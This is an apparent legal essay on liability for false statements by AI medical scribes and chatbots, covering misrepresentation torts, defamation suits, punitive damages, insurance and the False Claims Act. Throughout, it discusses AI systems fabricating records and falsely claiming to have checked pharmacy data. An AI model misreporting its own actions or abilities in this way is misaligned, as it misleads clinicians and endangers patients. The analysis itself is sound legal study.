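Some American courts have been harder on speakers. In a case where false statements about a house were defended as made in good faith, the Arkansas Supreme Court said that fraud also covers people who assert something without knowing whether it is true. Gerald Rapp's 1957 note describes an Ohio ruling that let purchasers sue a broker for deceit without proving that the broker knew the statement was false.

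Those cases concern money, but the Restatement (Second) of Torts has separate rules for physical harm, which Leonard's *The Rise of Neo-Scientists Advocating for Polluters* sets out in detail.

| Rule | What the injured person must show about the speaker | Usual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit (*Derry v. Peek*) | Knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care | Financial |
| Section 310, conscious misrepresentation | Knew it was false, or knew that they lacked the knowledge they claimed | Physical |
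| Section 311, negligent misrepresentation | Was careless in finding out the facts or in passing them on | Physical |
| Section 402B, misstatement about goods sold | Nothing about state of mind | Physical |

Section 310 requires that the speaker intended the statement to make someone act in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm, or should have realised that it probably would. The speaker need not have wished to hurt anyone. Section 311 requires only carelessness, and a comment applies it particularly to people whose business is giving information on which others' safety depends. Section 402B, the rule about advertising and labels, is the most favourable to the injured person. The comments in LSU Law's copy distinguish it from the rule about defective products.

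Sections 310 and 311 both protect people who never heard the false statement. That protection is essential in the allergy case, where the doctor reads the software's output and the patient gets the penicillin. Leonard cites a 1971 New Hampshire case with the same structure. An electrical contractor gave false information about the availability of safety equipment, a general contractor relied on it, and a worker was injured because nobody used the equipment. The court held both contractors liable to the worker. A vendor and a doctor could likewise both be at fault and both be liable to the patient.

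States differ in which of these rules they accept. In 2007, Leonard listed Ohio, Iowa, Illinois, Texas and New York among the states that recognised section 311, while Minnesota allowed negligent misrepresentation claims only for financial loss.

### Why an invention can count as a conscious misrepresentation

Under section 310, a speaker is liable for a false statement if he knows "that he has not the knowledge which he professes". This wording matters for fabricated outputs. Suppose a ward clerk completing a discharge form finds no information about allergies and writes "no known drug allergies" because the form needs an entry. The clerk doesn't know that the patient is allergic to penicillin, so the statement is not a lie in the ordinary sense. But it implies that somebody asked about allergies, and the clerk knows that nobody did. Section 310 therefore treats the clerk the same way as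 one who reads the allergy result and writes the opposite.

*Defendant's Knowledge Of The Falsity Of The Representation*, an old legal text from Chest of Books, gives the reason. Speakers are conscious either that they know something or that they do not, and someone who claims to know something while conscious of not knowing it acts in bad faith. Leonard's main example is an environmental consultant who recommends drilling test wells, cannot get the polluter to pay for them, and then reports that the contamination stops at a certain point. The consultant may turn out to be right, but if the report is wrong and a family keeps drinking from its well, the consultant's ignorance is part of the case against the consultant. Leonard represents citizens and community groups against polluters and reads the rule broadly, but this example follows closely from the rule's text.

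The law separates people who honestly believe that they know from people who don't, so a fabricated statement can fall on either side. A patient with a memory disorder who sincerely describes a visit that never took place is on the innocent side. The ward clerk lacks that honest belief and is on the other side, along with the liar. A vendor that proved its model had merely invented an allergy line would therefore not have proved the equivalent of an honest mistake. The closest match to the clerk is a model that outputs a guess without qualification even though its internal signals mark it as a guess.

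The rule could also apply to a doctor. Signing a discharge note implies some personal knowledge of its contents, and a doctor who signs a draft without reading it knows they lack that knowledge. If a second doctor relies on the note and injures the patient, the patient could at least argue that the first doctor made a conscious misrepresentation. The first doctor could reply that they trusted the software and honestly believed the note. That defense would depend on whether a signature means that the contents are true as far as the doctor knows or that the doctor has checked them. Malpractice law already gives the patient a simpler claim, so few lawyers would need this argument.

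Statements of opinion can also lead to liability. A court opinion in the Caselaw Access Project quotes the torts scholar William Prosser, who wrote that when someone appears to have special knowledge, their opinion implies that they know facts that justify it. A woman in that case had called a builder one of the best in the area when he had never built anything. A vendor would be in much the same position if its sales staff called an AI scribe "safe for medication histories" when the vendor had never tested it on any.

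### A health case: *Doe v. Dilling*

Proving what a speaker knew can be very hard, even when the speaker is human and testifies. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Doe v. Dilling* (2008), the plaintiff, Jane Doe, had contracted HIV from her fiancé, Albert Dilling. From 1997 his parents repeatedly told her that he had heavy-metal poisoning. When she asked his mother directly whether it could be AIDS, she said no. Doe learned the truth on November 2, 1999, and Albert died later that month. Doe sued his parents over the delay in her own treatment, and a jury awarded her $2 million.

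In *Doe v. Dilling* (2006), the Illinois Appellate Court accepted that fraud can cover physical harm outside business, relying on another section of the Restatement, 557A. But it set aside Doe's verdict because it thought she was not justified in believing the parents. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed with the result but refused to extend fraud to a private family matter on these facts. It noted that Doe lived with Albert, watched him deteriorate, went to his medical appointments and could have taken a blood test.

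The court also found that Doe had not shown the parents knew. Albert had told a urologist in 1992 that he was HIV-positive, but there was no evidence that the urologist or anyone else had passed this on. A former son-in-law testified that Albert's mother had mentioned AIDS in about November 1998 and that the parents had said they had not yet met Doe, but by Doe's own account they had known her for more than a year by then. The father maintained that his son never had AIDS and that a doctor had misdiagnosed him. If he believed that, *Derry v. Peek* would protect him, however unreasonable the belief.

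The Supreme Court did not discuss section 310 in its analysis. The section's second branch might have suited Doe better, because she would not have needed to prove that the parents knew about the HIV. According to Doe, Albert's mother had said that heavy-metal poisoning was his only health problem and that his father, a food and drug lawyer, was a medical expert in these matters. Neither parent was a medical practitioner. A jury could have found that they claimed knowledge they knew they lacked, though Doe would still have had trouble establishing reliance.

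The decision would protect a software vendor less than it protected the Dillings, because a vendor deals with hospitals commercially. The court also distinguished earlier rulings against adoption agencies that had lied about children's health, partly because only the agencies had the information. A vendor with unpublished test results is more like an adoption agency than a fiancé's parents. The reliance point would help the vendor in variant B, where the doctor could have opened the allergy list. Justice Kilbride, who agreed with the result, thought that the victim of an intentional lie should be able to rely on it unless it is obviously false. On that view, a doctor's failure to check would matter much less.

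### A model is not a legal person

If an employee lies to a customer at work, the employer is usually liable for the lie, and the law treats much of what employees learn in their jobs as the employer's knowledge. A language model is neither a person nor an employee. A patient cannot sue it, and no established rule treats its internal representations as the vendor's knowledge.

It is easier to attribute an AI system's false statement to an organization than to attribute knowledge that the statement was false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A fraud claim would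 have required someone at the airline who knew the information was false or did not care whether it was true.

The best-known decision on whose knowledge counts is a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trading. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's trading platform cut off its market data. Software belonging to another company, B2C2, then sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But the programs had traded with each other while nobody at B2C2 was watching.

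In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known or believed when he wrote the software and at any time up to the trades. He had set an extreme fallback price in case market data ran short, and the majority found that he had not done so to exploit other people's mistakes. B2C2 therefore lacked the necessary knowledge. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the answer obvious.

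The majority's approach depends on the software being deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so the programmer's state of mind could stand in for the program's. That describes a language model poorly. No engineer writes the line "no known drug allergies" or decides when it will appear, and the engineers will almost always have had nothing in mind about the particular patient. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had anticipated the problem. He compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender and did not decide how the law should treat an artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own. Some scholars would hold software to objective standards, so that courts would not need to find a state of mind at all.

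### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

Defamation cases have produced the most detailed rulings on what an AI company knows about its model's falsehoods. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and the model summarised them accurately. When he then gave it a link, the model first responded that it could not open links. After repeated attempts, it described a suit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement and named the treasurer as Mark Walters, who hosts a nationally syndicated American radio show about gun rights. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that none of this was true, and he did not publish it.

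A Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the model's warnings, OpenAI's disclaimers and what Riehl already knew. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no damage.

The court's treatment of fault matters more for medicine. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it produced false statements. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, since no developer could then offer a language model, whatever care it took. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove *actual malice*,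 meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Because he could not prove ordinary negligence, he could not meet this higher standard either.

Nobody appears to have examined what information the model had when it named Walters. If the pasted text was still in the conversation, the output contradicted its input and could count as knowingly false as well as fabricated. That evidence might not have helped Walters, because the court was looking for knowledge at OpenAI. Yaron Dori, a lawyer at Covington, reports that the court also cited expert evidence that the journalist's own prompting ("Prompt Engineering techniques", in the expert's words) had contributed to the error. A vendor could make the same argument about a doctor who repeatedly prompted an AI scribe to fill a blank field.

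The ruling is a weak guide to a well-prepared medical case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls Walters's suit terrible and warns against drawing much from it. It also notes that industry practice is a difficult standard to use because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the practice. A patient with a good expert could show what Walters did not, such as a routine comparison between the draft and the allergy list, and a doctor who gave the penicillin evidently did believe the output.

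Later cases have gone less well for developers. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued, among other things, that Starbuck alleged no facts showing actual malice. At this preliminary stage, Adams had to assume that the allegations were true, and under Delaware law Starbuck needed only a conceivable chance of success. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

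To show malice, Starbuck relies partly on output in which, he alleges, Google's AI described a bias engineered into it to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls his theory of malice "sensational". The output is also weak evidence, because a model's account of its maker's motives is at least as likely to be invented as its account of Starbuck's criminal record, and his own complaint is that the model generates false claims about him. Patients' lawyers will probably be tempted to use similar evidence, since a chatbot asked whether it knew its advice was wrong will often produce an apology and a statement that it did.

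Private companies may find it easier to win defamation suits than public figures, who must prove malice. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over a Google AI Overview (the AI-written summary above search results). The overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says the sources cited in the summary did not support the claim. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million in damages. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

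A Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The court approved a temporary injunction, and Google will appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management. German law grants this kind of injunction without proof of fault, so the court could order Google to stop without deciding what anyone there knew. Such an order would come too late for a patient who has already had anaphylaxis and needs compensation.

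### Adding up what employees know

Knowledge in a large company is often divided among employees. Suppose an engineer at a vendor knows that its software has no connection to any pharmacy. A colleague who reviews sample outputs has seen the sentence "I have checked the pharmacy record" and assumes that the connection exists. Neither knows that the sentence is false. Whether the law treats the company as knowing depends on whether a court will combine what the two employees know.

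In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by dividing up its work so that no employee knew all the facts. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required.

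Courts are much less willing to combine different people's knowledge in fraud cases. In the English case *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its structural problems, but the agent who reassured the buyers did not. The buyers lost because the judges would not combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statements to establish fraud. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), an American appeals court rejected collective knowledge under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Judges in securities cases have usually looked for an individual who made or approved the statement and knew it was false. Judge Richard Posner allowed for an exception in one such case, *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008). He gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. A court could then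 infer that someone senior knew, even if no individual had been identified.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the case that created the actual malice rule, the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its own news files would have exposed. The US Supreme Court held that having the stories on file did not mean that the Times knew of the errors, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. Variant B looks similar from the vendor's side. The allergy was in the record, and the record was in the model's input, but nobody at the vendor had read either. On the reasoning in *Sullivan*, the vendor did not know about the allergy merely because the information was in the system.

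This gives companies some incentive not to look, though the doctrine of wilful blindness limits that incentive. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A vendor that cancelled its allergy tests after worrying early results might meet that description, while one that never thought of running them would merely be careless.

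### Whether notice of one error is knowledge of the next

A vendor that has received one complaint about a false allergy line will say that it fixed that note and knows nothing about the next one. In Starbuck's case, too, the strength of the evidence depends on what the complaints said. He complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and again in February 2024. The employee who had been handling his concerns wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. That is strong evidence that Google knew its tools were producing falsehoods about Starbuck. But Adams did not have the letters and could not tell which falsehoods they named. This matters because a complaint about a false link to a white supremacist does not give a company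 notice that its model will later generate a false claim about a shooting.

Suppose an AI scribe writes a million notes a year, and 100 of them contradict a listed allergy. Once the vendor has learned this from its own figures, it knows that about 100 patients a year will have a dangerous line in their notes. But it can still honestly believe that any particular note is right about the allergy, because the chance of such a contradiction is one in 10,000. The American Law Institute's more recent restatement on physical harm takes a similar view of intent. Knowing that harm is bound to happen to someone generally does not count as intending it unless the victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group. So the vendor's figures would support a claim of negligence, and perhaps recklessness if it did nothing, but they would not easily prove that it knew a particular patient's note was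 false.

A false capability claim is different because it is false every time. If the software cannot access pharmacy records, every statement that it has checked them is false, and the vendor can learn from one complaint that all future statements of this kind will be false too. Knowing about the class of outputs is then almost the same as knowing about a single output.

*Walters* is consistent with this. The judge rejected the idea that knowing a model can err makes its developer negligent for every error, but the case did not involve a developer that knew of a specific, repeated and checkable fault. A disclaimer also protects a developer less when it has such knowledge. Leonard argues that consultants cannot escape liability by writing that a conclusion rests on "available information" when they know the investigation was inadequate. A vendor's general warning about AI mistakes has the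 same weakness.

### Two health cases where people made the choices

None of these puzzles arises when a person decided what the software would tell doctors. Practice Fusion sold electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts during appointments. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, later identified as Purdue Pharma, which had paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped shape the alert, which offered doctors treatment options that included extended-release opioids. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019.

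The alert followed fixed rules, and it could have misled doctors without containing a false sentence, because they would have taken it for neutral clinical advice. Prosecutors had no reason to examine the software's internal representations, because the company's dealings with the manufacturer showed what its staff wanted the alert to achieve. A modern vendor could get the same effect by instructing a language model to favour a sponsor's drug. The resulting recommendation might look like sycophancy or a hallucination in the transcript, but it would be the result of a human decision, and investigators would find the evidence in the instructions and the contract.

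At least four large Texas hospitals used software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' conditions and draft notes. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's consumer protection law and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figures and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

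The disputed statement in that case was the company's own advertising. An unsupported accuracy rate fits the second branch of section 310 well, because a company that states a rate is claiming to have measured it. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one note in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors. By comparison, doctors at UC Davis rated invented content as seriously harmful in 2.5% of the drafts they checked from a different scribe. The two figures may use quite different definitions of severe, which is why the settlement's demand for definitions matters. A company that published such a rate without checking enough notes would know it had no basis for the rate, even if the rate was correct. The settlement did not establish that Pieces did this.

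Section 402B could also apply to an advertised rate if a court accepts that software is a product. The patient need not have seen the advertisement, because a comment to the section allows reliance by the buyer who passed the product on, in this case the hospital.

### Variants C and D

In variant C, the software's output stated that it had checked the pharmacy records, which it could not reach. A human pharmacist who wrote that without access to the records would clearly be making a conscious misrepresentation, but when software produces the statement, the result depends on who at the vendor knew what, and when. If nobody at the vendor had seen the model produce the claim, the patient has a negligence case under section 311, because the vendor should have tested what its product would state about its own abilities. If one employee knew that there was no connection to the records and another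 knew that the model was producing the claim, the court would have to combine their knowledge, which is unlikely in a fraud claim. Once a hospital complains to someone at the vendor who understands the system, the vendor knows that every repetition is false. A patient injured a month after that complaint therefore has a far stronger claim than one injured the day before it. The vendor could still argue that section 310 covers only statements made by a person, and no court seems to have settled that question.

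The patient could also sue the hospital if its IT department knew that the software couldn't access pharmacy records and that doctors were being told it could, but failed to tell the doctors.

In Variant D, the vendor's tests had shown the fault before the product went on sale, but a known fault is not in itself a false statement. If the vendor told hospitals that allergy lines were reliable, and the person who approved that claim had read the test report, this is conscious misrepresentation regardless of the model's internal state. That finding can also expose the vendor to punitive damages and put its insurance cover in doubt. If the report never left the testing team, the vendor will argue that its sales staff spoke honestly, which again raises the dispute about collective knowledge.

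If the vendor told hospitals nothing about allergies, the patient has to show that the vendor had a duty to speak. Leonard reports that Ohio courts have disagreed about whether silence can amount to negligent misrepresentation, and suggests that the claim is stronger when the speaker both omits a fact and makes misleading statements. A vendor that publishes its overall error rate but omits the allergy results comes close to doing both. If the vendor has published nothing, a product liability claim for failure to warn is safer for the patient, because the test report proves that the vendor could have known of the danger.

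## What changes in a case when the falsehood was known?

Compensation pays for a patient's losses, so it usually doesn't depend on what anyone knew. A patient who suffers brain damage from anaphylaxis needs the same care whether nobody noticed that a model had invented a line about allergies or the vendor had known about the fault for a year. But knowledge can expose a vendor to punitive damages and leave it without insurance coverage. It can also give a patient longer to sue and make a wrong Medicare bill a violation of the False Claims Act. That Act is federal, but the other rules vary by state. This section uses California's because the main suits over ChatGPT's medical advice are there.

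### Compensation and its limits

California does not limit damages for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3333.2* sets out a cap on damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and disfigurement, when a patient sues a health care provider or institution for professional negligence. The cap was $250,000 until a 2022 law raised it, and AllLaw gives the 2026 figures as $470,000 for an injury and $650,000 for a death. Up to three caps can apply in one case if several providers and institutions are at fault, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Fairness for Injured Patients*, which would allow an injured patient up to $1.41 million for these losses.

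The cap doesn't normally protect software vendors. Terms.Law notes that a defendant's status under the statute depends on its licensing, organisation and affiliations, and few AI companies hold a medical licence. A doctor can lose that protection by doing something worse than negligence. In *Perry v. Shaw* (2001), a California appeals court refused to apply the cap to a surgeon who had enlarged a patient's breasts without her consent, because that was battery.

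Knowledge can also change how defendants share compensation. Each defendant may have to pay all of the economic loss, but normally owes only its own percentage of the non-economic loss. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that intentional wrongdoers cannot reduce what they owe for non-economic loss because someone else was negligent. A vendor that deliberately misled hospitals would therefore owe all of the patient's non-economic loss, even if the doctor had been careless.

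### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant and are added to compensation. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294* requires the patient to prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the patient can prove malice without showing that anyone wanted to cause harm. Fraud includes intentionally concealing an important fact in order to injure someone or deprive them of their rights.

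These are all descriptions of people, so the model's knowingly false output in variant B would not in itself support punitive damages. The patient would need evidence about the vendor's staff. California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages*, requires the patient to show that an officer, director or managing agent committed the misconduct, approved it or knew about it in advance.

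A managing agent is someone with substantial authority over decisions that set company policy. A head of clinical safety who decides whether a product is ready to sell probably qualifies, while an engineer who runs the allergy tests and files a report probably doesn't. This requirement is stricter than the ordinary rules for attributing an employee's knowledge to a company. Lawyers can dispute who qualifies, and in a case before the Santa Barbara Superior Court (2026), the plaintiffs argued that this is generally a question of fact.

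Doctors and hospitals have a further protection. A patient suing them for professional negligence needs a judge's permission to ask for punitive damages, and to get it must show a substantial probability of winning them. A patient suing a vendor over a defective product doesn't need this permission.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and that when the compensation is large, the limit might be an award equal to it.

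### The allergy case in dollars

Suppose the patient has $2 million in economic losses and $3 million in non-economic losses, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the doctor and 40% to the vendor. In variant A, the model invented the line and nobody at the vendor knew that it invented things. The doctor's share of the non-economic loss is $1.8 million, which the cap cuts to $470,000. The vendor has no cap and owes its full share of $1.2 million. With the economic losses included, the patient wins $3.67 million.

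In variant D, the same line appears in the same note, but the vendor's tests had shown the fault before the product went on sale. The award then depends on who saw the results and what they did next.

| | A: nobody at the vendor knew | D: only the testers knew | D: an executive knew and told hospitals the allergy lines were reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
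| Non-economic loss the patient can recover | $1.67 million | $1.67 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | None | None | $5 million |
| Total | $3.67 million | $3.67 million | $10 million |

The $10 million figure assumes that the jury finds intentional misrepresentation and sets punitive damages equal to the compensation. The patient could base that claim on section 310 of the Restatement, the rule on conscious misrepresentation, which California's Supreme Court adopted in *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997). In that case, school districts had written letters recommending a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. The court let a student at his next school sue the districts even though she had never read the letters.

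The middle column may understate the vendor's liability. Jurors who read an ignored test report might assign the vendor 70% of the fault instead of 40%. The doctor would still owe $470,000, because 30% of $3 million is above the cap, but the vendor's share would rise to $2.1 million and the total to $4.57 million. Even so, most of the difference between $3.67 million and $10 million depends on whether one executive read a report and what the executive then told customers.

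### When a worse finding pays the patient less

Liability insurance often supplies most of the money a patient can collect on a judgment. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, relieves an insurer of liability for "a loss caused by the wilful act of the insured" but keeps negligence covered. A company cannot avoid this exclusion by buying a different policy, because courts read it into every insurance policy, as the California Supreme Court's *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia* explains.

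The exclusion can do the most harm to the injured person. In *J. C. Penney v. M. K.* (1991), an insurer provided a lawyer for a man who had molested a child, but also sued him, the child and her mother for a ruling that it owed nothing. The California Supreme Court ruled for the insurer, so the family could collect only from the man's own assets.

Selling flawed software is very different from that case, and a court would have to decide whether it was wilful. Californian courts have required that the defendant either meant to cause harm or acted intentionally, knowing that harm was highly probable or substantially certain. A vendor whose own figures predict 100 dangerous notes a year could meet the last part of that test, although it would reply that most of those notes injure nobody because a doctor or nurse catches the error.

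A finding of wilfulness can also remove cover from related claims that would otherwise have been insured. Hasan, in *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage*, describes a 2023 federal ruling on a talent agency's insurance. The court excluded one claim because it was necessarily wilful, and excluded others that were not necessarily wilful because they were inseparably intertwined with it. If a patient pleaded both fraud and negligence over the same allergy line, an insurer could use the same argument to refuse cover for the negligence claim. But courts do not always accept such exclusions. *California Insurance Code Section 533 Does Not Necessarily Bar Coverage* reports a state appeals ruling from the same year that left open the possibility of cover for police officers' claims of retaliation.

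Suppose the vendor in the allergy case is a start-up with a $5 million policy and $500,000 of its own, and the doctor has ample insurance. After an ordinary negligence verdict, the patient collects the full $3.67 million. After a fraud verdict, the judgment is $10 million, but the vendor's insurer pays nothing. The patient gets $2.47 million from the doctor's insurer (all of the economic loss plus the capped amount) and $500,000 from the start-up. The total is $2.97 million, which is $700,000 less than the patient would have collected if the vendor had been found only negligent.

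There is a realistic risk that a small AI company could not pay a judgment against it. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) describes a hypothetical by the physician Sarah Matt in which an AI-drafted note becomes evidence two years after the visit, when the vendor may no longer exist. The problem mostly disappears with a company as large as OpenAI, which could pay such a judgment itself.

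The patient's lawyer may be able to win punitive damages without losing the insurance money. In *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1982), which concerned a drunk driver, California's Supreme Court held that conscious disregard of safety can justify punitive damages without being wilful in the sense of section 533. The insurer then still pays the compensation, but public policy forbids it to pay the punitive damages. If the lawyer proved only that an executive knew about the test results and sold the product anyway, the patient might collect $3.67 million from insurers and up to $500,000 in punitive damages from the start-up. Proving outright deceit could put the insurance money at risk, so a lawyer with an email that proves it would have a good reason to give it less emphasis at trial.

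### Concealment and the time to sue

A patient suing a California doctor or hospital for negligence must do so within one year of discovering the injury, or of when a reasonably diligent person would have discovered it, and within three years of the injury itself. Proof of fraud or intentional concealment extends the three-year limit under *Code of Civil Procedure section 340.5*, as published by Public.Law. It does not extend the one-year limit, according to a passage from *Butler v. Paraguya* (2015) quoted by the legal research service Alexi.

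This would rarely matter in the allergy case, because anaphylaxis is obvious and the patient can ask for the notes within days. It matters more when the harm is slow. Suppose an AI scribe writes that a doctor examined a mole and found it harmless, though nobody looked at it. The patient's first symptoms of skin cancer appear in March 2026, but she has no reason to suspect the note until June 2030. If the clinic never noticed the error, her claim is more than a year too late. If the clinic found the false entry in 2027 and kept quiet, she has until June 2031 to bring her claim.

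The false line conceals the missed examination whether or not anyone knew it was false, but the statute requires *intentional* concealment, and only the people at the clinic could have intended it. A hospital that audits its AI notes therefore takes on a practical duty to tell patients about the errors it finds, or risks facing claims that would otherwise have expired.

A patient who can prove fraud may escape these limits. Alexi's *What is the statute of limitations for actions arising from medical negligence?* quotes a 2018 appeals court noting that courts have let fraud claims against providers proceed outside section 340.5. The section does not cover vendors that are not health care providers. A patient normally has two years to sue them for personal injury, and three years from discovering the facts to sue for fraud.

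### An invented examination on a Medicare bill

A false note can also cost the government money. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal funds or causes someone else to submit one. In the text published by GovInfo, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, and reckless disregard of it. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *United States v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999) that negligence and innocent mistakes do not create liability. Since the US Supreme Court's *SuperValu* decision in 2023, courts ask what the defendant actually believed, so a clinic that suspected its bills were wrong cannot rely on a reasonable-sounding excuse that its lawyers thought of later.

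In a typical example from UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!*, an AI scribe records a normal heart rhythm and no leg swelling during a routine follow-up, although nobody examined the patient's heart. UTHealth warns that these findings could support a higher bill. In an ordinary office visit they usually shouldn't, because doctors have not used the history and examination to choose the billing level since 2021, as the Medicare contractor CGS Medicare (2024) explains. The risk is clearer when Medicare pays for an examination separately.

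One such service is the screening pelvic and breast examination, which has its own billing code. Noridian's *Screening Pelvic Examinations* states that the doctor must complete at least seven listed elements, and that a Pap test can take place at the same visit. Suppose a doctor takes only a Pap sample, but the scribe fills in seven elements of an examination, the doctor signs, and the billing software adds the code. The extra payment is small. A Montana state programme, for example, pays $39.24 for the examination.

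If the clinic acted knowingly, it owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, which in 2025 was at least $14,308. For 500 such bills at Montana's price, the loss would be $19,620 and triple that would be $58,860, but the minimum penalties would exceed $7.1 million. Most cases settle for far less. A clinic that did not act knowingly would only have to repay the $19,620.

A doctor can less easily plead ignorance here than in the allergy case. The doctor was in the room and knows whether the examination took place, so one who reads the note and still signs it has actual knowledge. A doctor who signs without reading is a harder case. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, told Shryock that nobody would be fully attentive to note 50 after 49 perfect ones. A single such lapse looks like negligence, but a doctor who stopped reading notes altogether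 after an audit had found invented examinations would look reckless.

McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) notes that billing systems keep audit trails, confidence scores and records of alerts that staff suppressed, which can help a whistleblower show what the clinic understood at the time. Recordings of visits are less reliable evidence because some AI scribes may not keep them, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, Congress's audit agency. Without a recording, the doctor's memory may be the only evidence of whether an examination happened.

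An innocent mistake can also become a knowing one later. Medicare requires providers to return overpayments within 60 days of identifying them, with up to 180 more days to investigate. Since January 2025, it has defined "identifying" by the same standard of knowledge as the False Claims Act. A clinic can therefore be liable for keeping overpayments after it learns that its scribe has been inventing examinations, even if every original bill was honest.

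Federal agencies have been preparing for such cases. The Justice Department's July 2025 statement, *DOJ-HHS False Claims Act Working Group*, lists manipulating electronic health records to increase the use of Medicare services among its priorities. Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026) reports that, in February 2026 guidance on Medicare Advantage, the health department's inspector general described AI-generated prompts to doctors as "potentially abusive and fraudulent conduct". Private insurers in Medicare Advantage receive more for sicker patients, so they gain from extra diagnoses. By July 2026, the inspector general was also using a model agreement to ask companies that settle fraud cases to identify where they use AI and verify its output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Straight from the Source* (2026).

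Insurers already blame AI for higher bills. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates the added cost at about $942 million over two years, with no matching increase in treatment (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Vendors reply that their tools record work that doctors used to leave out. Both could be partly right, and billing totals cannot distinguish an invented examination from a real one that a doctor would have forgotten to record.

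In the cases that have led to settlements or convictions so far, people either admitted arranging the false records or were accused of it. Vohra, a large wound-care company, agreed in November 2025 to pay $45 million over allegations that it had programmed its records software to bill Medicare for surgery regardless of what the doctor had done, and to create false notes to support the bills. The Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* adds that there has been no finding of liability. In Minneapolis, two men pleaded guilty to wire fraud after billing Medicaid for housing services they never provided and using ChatGPT to write fake client notes, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*.

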